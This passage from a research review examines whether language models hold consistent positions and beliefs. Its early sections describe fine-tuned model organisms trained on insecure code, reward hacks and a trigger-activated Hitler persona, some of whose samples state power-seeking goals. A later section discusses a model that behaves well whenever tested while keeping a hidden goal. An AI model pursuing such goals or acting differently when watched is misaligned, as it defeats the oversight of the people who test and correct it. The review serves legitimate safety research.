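- Two "Econ" models had learned from technical economics answers with a left-wing or right-wing slant.

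When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 20 times who it was, it took the same position every time. The insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities.

Most studies of such models report how often they give misaligned answers, meaning answers that conflict with what their developers intended. That figure doesn't show whether a model's character is stable. A model that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time might do so on every sample for 40% of the questions, or on 40% of the samples for every question. It would make sense to speak of the model's goal or view on a particular question only in the first case.

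A few targeted questions can make a model's identity look more stable than it is, as happened with the Wolf model. Its creators asked for its name, its parents' names, its birthplace and its doctor, and reported that it had adopted Hitler's persona. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was. The training therefore seems to have made Hitler a likely topic in any context, rather than giving the model one identity of its own. Another version was trained mostly on ordinary answers, and to give Hitler's answers only after a trigger phrase. When the trigger was present, it confused the two questions in the same way.

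*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The difference revealed the subject even on the first few tokens of random text, and adding it to a model's activity produced text resembling the training data. Because this bias is active even on random text, it could well lead a model to bring up the subject in answers where it doesn't belong.

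Self-descriptions also varied. Earlier researchers had asked the insecure-code model to rate the security of its code and its alignment with human values from 0 to 100, and took the ratings as evidence that it could report its own behaviour. Graham and colleagues instead asked it an open question about how it differed from a standard assistant. One reply mentioned that it could write malware and that its training data had more examples of bad behaviour, which is fairly accurate. Another described a model designed to write romance. Replies this accurate or absurd were uncommon, and most were generic hints at being unfiltered or ordinary statements about being helpful. The Scatological model described its training correctly more often, but also claimed to have Taylor Swift's persona. A single number cannot show most of these contradictions, so the ratings could look more consistent than the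 self-descriptions.

Some models produced one sample that admitted to bad intentions and another that justified them. When asked about unintended goals, the insecure-code model gave one answer about seeking as much power as possible and another about wanting to improve the world even if that meant breaking rules. Graham and colleagues suggest that the original harmlessness training still affects the model and blends with the new behaviour. They did not examine the model's internal activity, so this is a guess.

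### Attempts to restore a single position

If the short, abrupt answers in the training data caused the instability, longer answers with more reasoning should reduce it. The researchers rewrote three data sets this way. The table also shows accuracy on GSM8K, the set of math word problems, on which the original GPT-4.1 scored 94%.

| Fine-tune | GSM8K, original data | GSM8K, data with reasoning | Fall in entropy (nats) |
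|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 78% | 93% | 0.27 |
| Wolf | 95% | 95% | 0.16 |
| Reward hacks | 74% | 85% | 0.33 |

All three models improved, but they still contradicted themselves much more often than ordinary chat models. The two that improved most had lost mathematical ability in the original fine-tuning and regained some of it, so general damage may have caused part of their inconsistency. The Wolf model contradicted itself even though it had lost no ability, so a model can be inconsistent without this kind of damage.

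Rewriting the economics answers in the tone of an AI assistant made no clear difference on the 175 questions, although the rewritten versions did well on a smaller test with varied prompts. Mixing the economics data with an equal amount of harmless data brought the models back to the level of ordinary ones. This mixing was not tested on the insecure-code data, and it could also weaken the behaviour that a model organism is meant to show. It may not always be enough, since the triggered version of Wolf still confused its own identity with the user's despite having mostly ordinary training data.

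These results make it risky to treat narrowly fine-tuned models as examples of a model that consistently pursues a bad goal, though such models may still be useful for studying other dangers. *Narrow finetuning is different* warns against extrapolating from them, but suggests that a future model's tendency to scheme (secretly work against its developers) might also be fragile and noticeable in unrelated contexts.

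### Checks on the judge and the questions

The gap between 0.06 and 0.89 nats depends on how the judge grouped the replies. Graham and colleagues had the judge group every set three times, shuffling the replies each time. The groupings had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.90, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. They agreed 92% of the time on whether a set contained one position or several. A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the main judge almost as closely as the main judge agreed with itself. The main judge made no mistakes on 87 artificial sets with known positions, including some where only one reply in 20 differed.

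Their remaining check is weaker. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used software to group similar replies. In 95% of the sets where the judge found more than one position, the software also found more than one group. But the software found an average of 6.3 groups per set, compared with the judge's 1.5 positions, so it would probably have split most sets anyway.

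Both judges are Claude models, as are six of the 16 ordinary models, and language models may favour their own outputs. Such a bias can't explain the gap between GPT-4.1 and the fine-tunes built on it, since none of them is a Claude model. The judge also had instructions not to invent contradictions and to split a group only if it could justify the split. High scores are therefore more convincing than low ones, because the judge may overlook subtle disagreements.

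The choice of questions may also favour ordinary chat models. Developers train those models to give the desirable answer on drink-driving, medical emergencies and escaping human control, so their answers should vary least on these subjects. The researchers decided for themselves which questions were clear and important, and had no independent test of either. Twenty samples will also miss most rare contradictions. If a model takes a position 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 replies will contain it.

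In a separate test, the researchers asked whether contradictions came from the wording of the prompt. They put 20 questions to each model in three versions, such as a neutral one, one that offered a tip and one that made a threat. They took 20 replies to each version, had the judge group all 60 together, and split the entropy into two parts:

total entropy = entropy due to the framing + average entropy within a framing

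Every ordinary model took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions. The insecure-code and reward-hacks models took more than one position on every question, and their entropy averaged 0.54 and 0.64 nats, respectively. In models with appreciable entropy, variation among answers to the same framing contributed several times more entropy than differences between framings, so most of their contradictions would appear even if the user never changed the prompt. By contrast, if a model said "yes" to users who hoped for a yes and "no" to everyone else, all of its entropy would come from the framing.

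### Splitting error into bias and variance

Graham and colleagues' results suggest that leading models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions. The less reassuring results in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) seem to show that models' failures become more erratic on harder tasks and sometimes as models grow. The paper tests the "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents behave less as if they were pursuing a single goal. If that is true of AI, a very capable system might be more likely to cause accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

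They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's typical answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around the typical one. The main measure, error-incoherence, is total variance divided by total error over a set of questions. It ranges from 0, where all error comes from bias, to 1, where all error comes from variance.

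The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on the multiple-choice sets GPQA and MMLU, taking at least 30 samples per question. They also changed the solved examples in the prompt for these two sets, so the variance includes some sensitivity to the prompt. They tested some of the models on software repair, scored by which tests the code passed, and on questions about AI safety, again with at least 30 samples per question.

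Some of the safety questions ask a model to choose between answers about its own survival. On one about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between A and B on nearly every sample. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. The switching may not reflect contradictory values, because the fixed options left no way to express indifference or to flag the question as unclear. The forced choices between lives have the same limitation.

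### Longer reasoning and scattered errors

Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning in all the settings that Hägele and colleagues tested. Harder questions generally draw longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers split the samples for each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but errors after longer reasoning were much more scattered. They found a similar result in software repair when they split the attempts by number of actions.

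*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, which is that a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one could make a plausible case for several. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. The correlation still holds under this objection, but the claim that longer reasoning makes a model erratic is weaker.

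The paper's results on reasoning budgets are also evidence against the idea that longer reasoning simply causes incoherence. When the researchers set the models to allow more reasoning, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign that an attempt is going badly, perhaps because the model keeps changing its approach. A user could still treat it as a reason to sample again. In a test with o4-mini, averaging the probabilities from several samples reduced variance in proportion to the number of samples and left bias unchanged. For the same reason, majority voting corrects scattered errors but not repeated ones.

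For open-ended safety questions, the researchers measured the spread of the answers' embeddings, and this spread usually grew with reasoning length too. This is weaker evidence of contradiction because embeddings also vary with wording. Graham and colleagues' software found about four times as many groups as their judge did.

### Larger models and the share of variance

The results on model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest questions.

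They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. In an earlier survey, one group of people ranked 60 animals, humans, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Only 15 people took part, including those who drew up the lists, and the rankings reflect their impressions rather than measured behaviour.

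Graham and colleagues object that the measure can call a model incoherent when it hardly ever changes its answer. Hägele and colleagues record each multiple-choice sample as a probability of 1 for the chosen letter and 0 for the others. Their main version averages the logarithms of these probabilities, after replacing each zero with a tiny number because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The average then puts nearly all the probability on the most common answer, even if its lead is small. For most vote counts, this gives approximately

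error-incoherence ≈ share of samples that differ from the most common answer ÷ share that are wrong

If a model is right eight times and wrong once, both shares are 1/9, so the score is 1. If it is right once and gives the same wrong answer eight times, the score is 1/9 ÷ 8/9, or 0.125. The model is equally consistent in both cases.

The first three columns below show vote counts that Graham and colleagues invented, and the last shows the scores they got from the original code. The entropies and Brier figures follow from the definitions. The Brier version, which Hägele and colleagues also used, averages the probabilities themselves and measures squared distances.

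| Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Entropy (nats) | Brier version | Main version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.940 |

The main version also gives a lower score to a model that answers at random than to one that is right eight times out of nine.

The same effect can make models look less consistent as they improve. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. On four questions it gives the same wrong answer every time, and on the other six it is right eight times out of ten. It makes 52 errors, 12 of which differ from its usual answer, so its score is about 0.23. A larger model is right nine times out of ten on every question. It is more accurate and slightly more consistent, giving its usual answer 90 times out of 100 compared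 with the small model's 88. But all ten of its errors differ from its usual answer, so its score is 1.

To see whether this mattered in practice, Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on the hardest fifth of MMLU. They used four other measures:

- the entropy of the answers
- how often two samples disagree
- how often a sample differs from the most common answer
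- how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. The same was true on GPQA, both on the full set and on its hardest fifth. But error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest.

### What the measure was meant to capture

Hägele and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the vote counts, because they set out to describe errors rather than all answers. If a model is right eight times and wrong once, its only error is an exception to its usual behaviour, so a score of 1 is correct. If it is wrong eight times in the same way, its errors are mostly systematic, so a low score is also correct. A model can therefore score low while being unreliable, or score high while rarely contradicting itself.

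Hägele and colleagues moved towards this narrower description after earlier criticism. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the paper for using "incoherence" to mean something far from its ordinary sense. In the discussion, a member of the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, explained that the measure is separate from the overall error rate and from how consistent a model is when it succeeds. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". These replies to the LessWrong post do not address Graham and colleagues' later reanalysis.

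The researchers also reported similar trends when they used other versions of the measure and when they asked leading models for a probability for each option instead of a single letter, so the tiny number substituted for zero probably didn't produce the results. But these checks don't answer the wider objection, because the Brier version also gives the two equally consistent models very different scores, 0.89 and 0.11. Any measure of variance as a share of error will tend to rise when a model stops making systematic mistakes.

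The rise in error-incoherence with model size on hard questions therefore does not show that larger models change their answers more often, and the reanalysis found that the largest models changed theirs less often than the smallest. In some model families, a larger share of the larger models' remaining errors comes from scatter, so resampling or voting should correct a larger share. Greater accuracy can't fully explain the increase in scatter's share, since error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions, where accuracy also improved.

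The finding about reasoning length is more robust. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, which would normally mean more systematic errors and lower error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. It also rose when the researchers compared samples for the same question with similar accuracy. Graham and colleagues' objection therefore doesn't explain this result, although the cause remains unclear.

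Research on preferences has produced different results about scale from the paper's original headline. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively and were less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Such cycles made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. These results concern whether different choices are consistent with each other rather than whether a model repeats its answer to one question, but they also provide no evidence that larger models are more erratic.

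There is much less evidence for predictions about future AI. Hägele and colleagues infer that failures may come to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of an untrained goal. The LessWrong post replies that a model with very little variance and even less bias would score close to 1, yet could still be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein answers that this would be better, because any bad behaviour would be less likely to serve the same goal across samples or over time. He also notes that a model that schemed consistently would show up as biased, but this is true only if the tests reveal the scheming. A model that behaved well whenever researchers tested it could score high on the few errors they saw and still have a consistent goal that none of their samples revealed.

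## Whether consistent answers show coherent beliefs

Saying that a model believes an answer is a stronger claim than saying that it gives the same answer 20 times out of 20. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. According to the entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them at any given moment. Someone who believes that Oslo is in Norway will therefore show it in many ways besides saying where Oslo is when asked.

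This suggests four tests, each covering more of a model's behaviour than the one before:

1. **Repetition:** the model says "Norway" every time someone asks which country Oslo is in.
2. **Rewording:** it also says "Norway" when someone asks which country Oslo belongs to.
3. **Related questions:** it denies that Oslo is in Sweden, and names Oslo when asked for Norwegian cities.
4. **Choices:** when planning a trip that must stay within Norway, it is willing to include Oslo.

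Only the third and fourth tests measure coherence, the fit between a model's answers to different but related questions and between its answers and its choices. Passing an earlier test doesn't guarantee passing a later one. GPT-4.1 often repeated an answer to a multiple-choice question but changed it when Ding shuffled the options.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give an example of the gap between the last two tests. A model says that an event has a 60% chance of happening, but refuses a bet at 2:1 odds. If the bet wins 2 points when the event happens and loses 1 when it doesn't, then by the model's own figure it is worth on average

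0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.8 points

The model might give a probability of 60% under every wording, give the opposite event 40%, and still refuse the bet every time. The 60% could still be meaningful, because the model may be averse to risk. An agent that weighted each point lost more than three times as heavily as each point gained would be right to refuse. If risk aversion explains the refusal, the model's other choices should show the same aversion, so testing this explanation takes many choices.

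### Facts recalled in only one direction

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and got 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent's name, it identified the child in only 33% of these pairs, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. GPT-4's training may have discouraged it from revealing personal information, but Llama 1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

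The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, with the name and description always in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of new questions containing the description. When the name came first, it gave the right name for none of them, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. The model trained with the description first passed the second test, since it answered correctly despite new wordings, but it failed the third, scoring 0.1% when given the name and asked for the description.

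The models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so they have the logic to do it. They more likely fail because pretraining teaches a model to predict later words from earlier ones. A sentence that starts with Barrington's name trains the model to produce the description from the name, but not the name from the description. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled data. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly the same in both directions, which suggests that the models understood inverse relations. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversed facts from near zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data.

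The problem is smaller in recent models but persists. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the article's preceding text. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the article's order and 74% when the question reversed that order. Letting the model reason first cut the gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

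Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. Another explanation is that the options let a model work forwards. If "Tom Cruise" is one of four options, the model can recall his mother and check whether she is the person named in the question. Reasoning might help in the same way, by producing names to check.

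Rewording made no significant difference in any of the study's 104 comparisons. This may still be compatible with the benefits of paraphrase sampling, because the comparisons looked at the overall distribution of scores. If one wording helps with some facts and hurts with others, the effects could cancel out.

### Probabilities that do not fit together

A model's stated probabilities can also contradict each other. If it gives a claim a probability of 70%, it should give the claim's negation 30%. Suppose it gives the negation 60% instead and buys bets at those prices. It would pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if the claim is true and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the claim is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so it loses 0.30 either way.

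In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested this on 160 items with three possible labels each. Some items were about whether one sentence follows from another, and others were about what a medical study had concluded. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They compared the open model Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

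| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of each pair's sum from 100% | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 6.7% |
| Qwen, stated in words | 12.2 points | 11.9% |
| Qwen, from the first token of its answer | 29.3 points | 41.7% |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, as measured by its token probabilities. These contradictions were just as large where it was confident. Jev's incoherence was about five times what variation between its runs would produce, so most of it would remain after averaging many repetitions. Newer or larger models may do much better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation were almost perfectly coherent.

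Probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. A desert forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain every day is coherent but badly calibrated.

Coherence also constrains how probabilities should change with new evidence. Bayes' theorem can be written as

ln(odds after) − ln(odds before) = ln(likelihood ratio)

where the likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is under one hypothesis as under the other. Suppose a model gives odds of 1 to 4 that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. The speaker then mentions preferring social observers, which the model considers six times as likely from an Austen reader. The odds should become 6 to 4, which raises Austen's share from 20% to 60%.

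*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) compared the two sides of this equation in 6,460 such cases, using base models with up to 14 billion parameters. The correlation between the two sides tended to rise with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for Qwen2.5 14B. But every model changed its probabilities too little. At Qwen's average rate, Austen's share would rise to only 37%. The correlation does not reflect this shortfall, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1.

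The test also measures the model's predictions about what a speaker will say next, which may differ from what the model itself would assert. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may be a poor measure of the beliefs that guide a model's actions.

### Behaviour or internal representation

Philosophers disagree about whether passing such tests would be enough for belief. On the interpretationist view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if its actions can be predicted well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder take this definition from Goldstein and Lederman. Internal structure is irrelevant under this definition, and a system can fail some tests and still have the belief. GPT-4 might therefore count as believing that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother if assuming it has that belief predicts enough of its other behaviour.

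Representationalists hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal representation with the right content, and that representation plays the right part in how the system forms, stores and revises its beliefs. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) describes this as probably the dominant view in recent academic philosophy, but defends a rival view, dispositionalism. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act and react as a believer typically would.

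The views can disagree about an imaginary lookup table that lists a sensible reply to every possible prompt. The table would pass all four tests, and the interpretationist definition seems to imply that it has beliefs. A representationalist could deny that it does, because each reply about Oslo is a separate entry and no single representation of Oslo's location produces them all.

Dispositionalists and representationalists also explain partial success differently. Dispositionalists claim that only they can explain "in-between" beliefs, where someone has some of the typical dispositions but lacks others. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that the best-known attempt to revive dispositionalism in this way fails. A fact that a model recalls in only one direction looks like an in-between case, but a representationalist might say that the model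 has the representation and cannot always retrieve it.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation. According to one family of these theories, an internal state represents what it carries information about. The experiments that changed a model's answers by altering its internal activity show that some of this information affects behaviour. They are less informative about particular beliefs, because a feature that marks Michael Jordan's name as familiar does not represent the fact that he played basketball.

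Consistent answers might not require the model to have any attitudes. Everyone who opens the same encyclopedia in a library finds the same answer, but the library has no beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a view of this kind, on which even a model's new sentences can get their meaning from human text. They then argue that the view faces a further difficulty they call the novel reference problem.

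### Predicting sixteen responses from one belief

Smolin and Wilder turned the interpretationist idea into a measurement. They used three kinds of yes-or-no question:

- Does this patient have chronic kidney disease?
- Is this player secretly a werewolf in Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles?
- Will the first version of a social-science experiment produce a higher average result than the second?

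Each kind had 500 cases, and nine models answered 16 prompts about each case at temperature 1. Three prompts asked how likely the answer was to be yes, and one asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 presented each of four decisions in three ways. For example, a model might be told to screen if the chance of disease was at least a third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that wins 2 or loses 1. An agent that maximised its average score would treat these three as the same decision.

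The researchers then inferred a single number z for each case, between 0 and 1, to stand for the model's degree of belief. For decisions, they assumed that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z))

where p is the chance that the model says yes. The constants a and b can differ between prompts but stay the same across cases. With a at 1.39 and b at 2, the model would accept a bet 5% of the time when its belief was 10%, half of the time when its belief was a third, and 90% of the time when its belief was 60%.

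To test this, they inferred z from the three likelihood responses and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. Both figures were much lower for weak models. Inferring two numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference.

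For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate on a framing or subject that the researchers had left out of the fitting. A single stated probability was enough to recover more than 90% of the predictive performance. This is compatible with earlier tests that found stated confidence badly calibrated, because a stated probability can be wrong about the world and still predict what the model will do.

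These results help explain how a model can report 60% confidence and still refuse the bet. Weaker models often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent rule. If a model's cut-off for bets were 70%, with b still at 2, it would accept only 29% of the time at a belief of 60%. A single inferred belief could then predict its refusals, although they would still be inconsistent with the odds offered. The strongest models mostly lacked these framing effects.

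A sceptic can object that the prompt contains all the evidence about the case. A model with sixteen separate habits, each responding to a patient's age and blood pressure, would also produce related answers. A medical risk calculator with a few thresholds attached would pass the test easily. Smolin and Wilder accept that someone could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. The results do show that a capable model's responses fit together well enough that one response can be used to predict another.

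The researchers also tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. For 30 cases of each kind, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The same model can therefore reach different views of the same evidence in separate conversations, and each view partly guides the answers that follow it.

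### Stated probabilities and medical decisions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated probability contains all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decisions. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout patient descriptions from four medical tasks. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had a condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

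Suppose a model outputs a 30% probability of a condition for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 50 of them with it. If that probability reflects all the information the model uses to diagnose, the condition should be equally common among the diagnosed and undiagnosed patients. If 40% of the diagnosed patients have it and 20% of the others do, the diagnoses reflect information that the stated probability left out.

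This happened for every combination of model and task, though the effect was often small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and both reasoning settings of GPT-5.

A stated probability is itself a sampled answer, so it may lack information because it is a noisy reading of a steadier judgement, not because the model is hiding something. Smolin and Wilder ran a related check using a belief inferred from 16 responses. For highly capable models, the decisions contained little information about the outcome beyond that belief. The check used different tasks and mostly different models, so this is only suggestive.

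A second requirement is that a model should become more inclined to diagnose a condition as its stated probability rises. This clearly held in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with no increase at some probability levels, and Llama's decisions on childhood fever violated the requirement.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. If a model estimates that 70% of patients like this one smoke, and gives the disease a probability of 50% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers, it should give 38% when the patient's smoking status is not provided. The models' errors were usually larger than a statistical baseline. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one, so a model's choices can follow its stated probabilities fairly closely even when those probabilities conflict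 with each other.

### Stability under challenge

Two beliefs can be equally strong but differ in how stable they are when other claims are considered. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile.

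Their measure combines two ideas from formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief. The Lockean thesis holds that believing a claim means giving it a probability above some threshold. The Humean thesis adds that the probability must stay above the threshold when one assumes any other claim that one does not disbelieve. The researchers turned this requirement into a score:

stability of P = share of claims x for which Pr(P given x) > t

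Here t is the threshold, and x ranges over every other claim in the set that the model believes or has no view on. If there are 1,000 such claims and the probability of P stays above t for 880 of them, the stability of P is 0.88. The researchers estimated the probabilities by probing the internal activity of 12 models on sentences of the form "Given x, P".

Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Different models also tended to have unusually fragile beliefs about the same claims. That could reflect how the claims relate to one another, but the researchers note that it could also come from the wording or the probe. Most pairs of claims have little to do with each other, and a sentence such as "Given that Surat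 is in India, Oslo is in Norway" may get a low score just because it is odd.

To see whether stability affects behaviour, they paired beliefs of similar probability and had a simulated user disagree with the model three times. The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36, and entirely below zero in one. The typical difference was small, about 1 to 3 percentage points per challenge. Stability therefore seems to predict resistance slightly better than probability alone, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

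### Answering repeatedly in one conversation

The repetition test uses fresh conversations, so no answer can influence the next. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, instead had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible. A model's own guesses are not evidence about the question, so they should not move its probabilities in a predictable direction. If option A has a probability of 60% now, its average probability ten answers later should still be 60%. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

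Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters violated it at first. On one common-sense question, Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, but they were no more accurate after settling. Across all the common-sense questions, the option Llama favoured in its run of answers was right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered directly. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%.

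The researchers also reduced the drift by fine-tuning the models so that their early probabilities matched their later ones. They warn that this makes a model's beliefs more stable whether or not those beliefs are true. Some of the original drift may have come from the unusual instructions, which included a sample list of varied answers.

### Tests on unfamiliar questions

Few of these experiments use unfamiliar questions. In most, the model is uncertain what to conclude from information in the prompt.

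| Test | Where the needed information comes from | Does it cover unfamiliar facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing invented facts | Fine-tuning | Only facts the model had just been taught |
| Reversing Wikipedia facts | Pretraining | Yes, including facts from rarely read pages |
| Claims and their negations | The prompt | No |
| Bayesian updating | The prompt and general knowledge | No |
| Sixteen responses per case | Mainly the prompt | No, although the outcomes are uncertain |
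| Medical probabilities and decisions | Mainly the prompt | No |
| Stability under challenge | Pretraining | Partly, since invented names appear in some of the other claims |
| Repeated answers in one conversation | Pretraining | Not separately |

The Wikipedia results suggest that some unfamiliar questions involve facts that a model has stored but cannot easily recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of pages, close to the 99.5% for the most-read fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-read pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-read ones. But anything with a Wikipedia page is relatively prominent, so the results provide little evidence about more obscure facts, such as Adam Kalai's birthday.

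A model can give varied answers about a birthday it doesn't know and still have coherent beliefs. If it spreads its guesses evenly over the year, it should give June a probability of about 8% and refuse an even bet on any single date. Its samples will hardly ever agree, so it fails the repetition test, but its probabilities and choices are consistent with each other.

The same model would be incoherent if it named 15 June in one conversation and 3 March in another, each time stating 85% confidence. At most one of the dates can be right, so the two confidence levels should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 170%. This excess is a better sign of incoherence than the change of date, and it may be common because models often overstate their confidence. Contradictory stances on values are harder to defend as coherent uncertainty when the model asserts each of them without qualification.

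A model can also pass the repetition test while unsure, since one that always gives its likeliest answer never varies.

A false belief can pass all four tests. Suppose a model's training text often gave the wrong birthday for someone, 15 June. The model might give that date under every wording, give Gemini as the person's star sign, and accept a bet on the date. Its answers would be coherent but wrong. Dies and colleagues similarly note that a mistaken judgement that resisted all counterevidence would be highly stable by their own measure.

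The model might instead repeat 15 June every time but give Capricorn as the person's star sign. The date would then look more like an isolated association than part of a coherent belief. Distinguishing these two kinds of persistent wrong answer requires a related question, not just a rewording of the original. The related question has to come in a fresh conversation, because otherwise the model could work out the star sign from its earlier guess.
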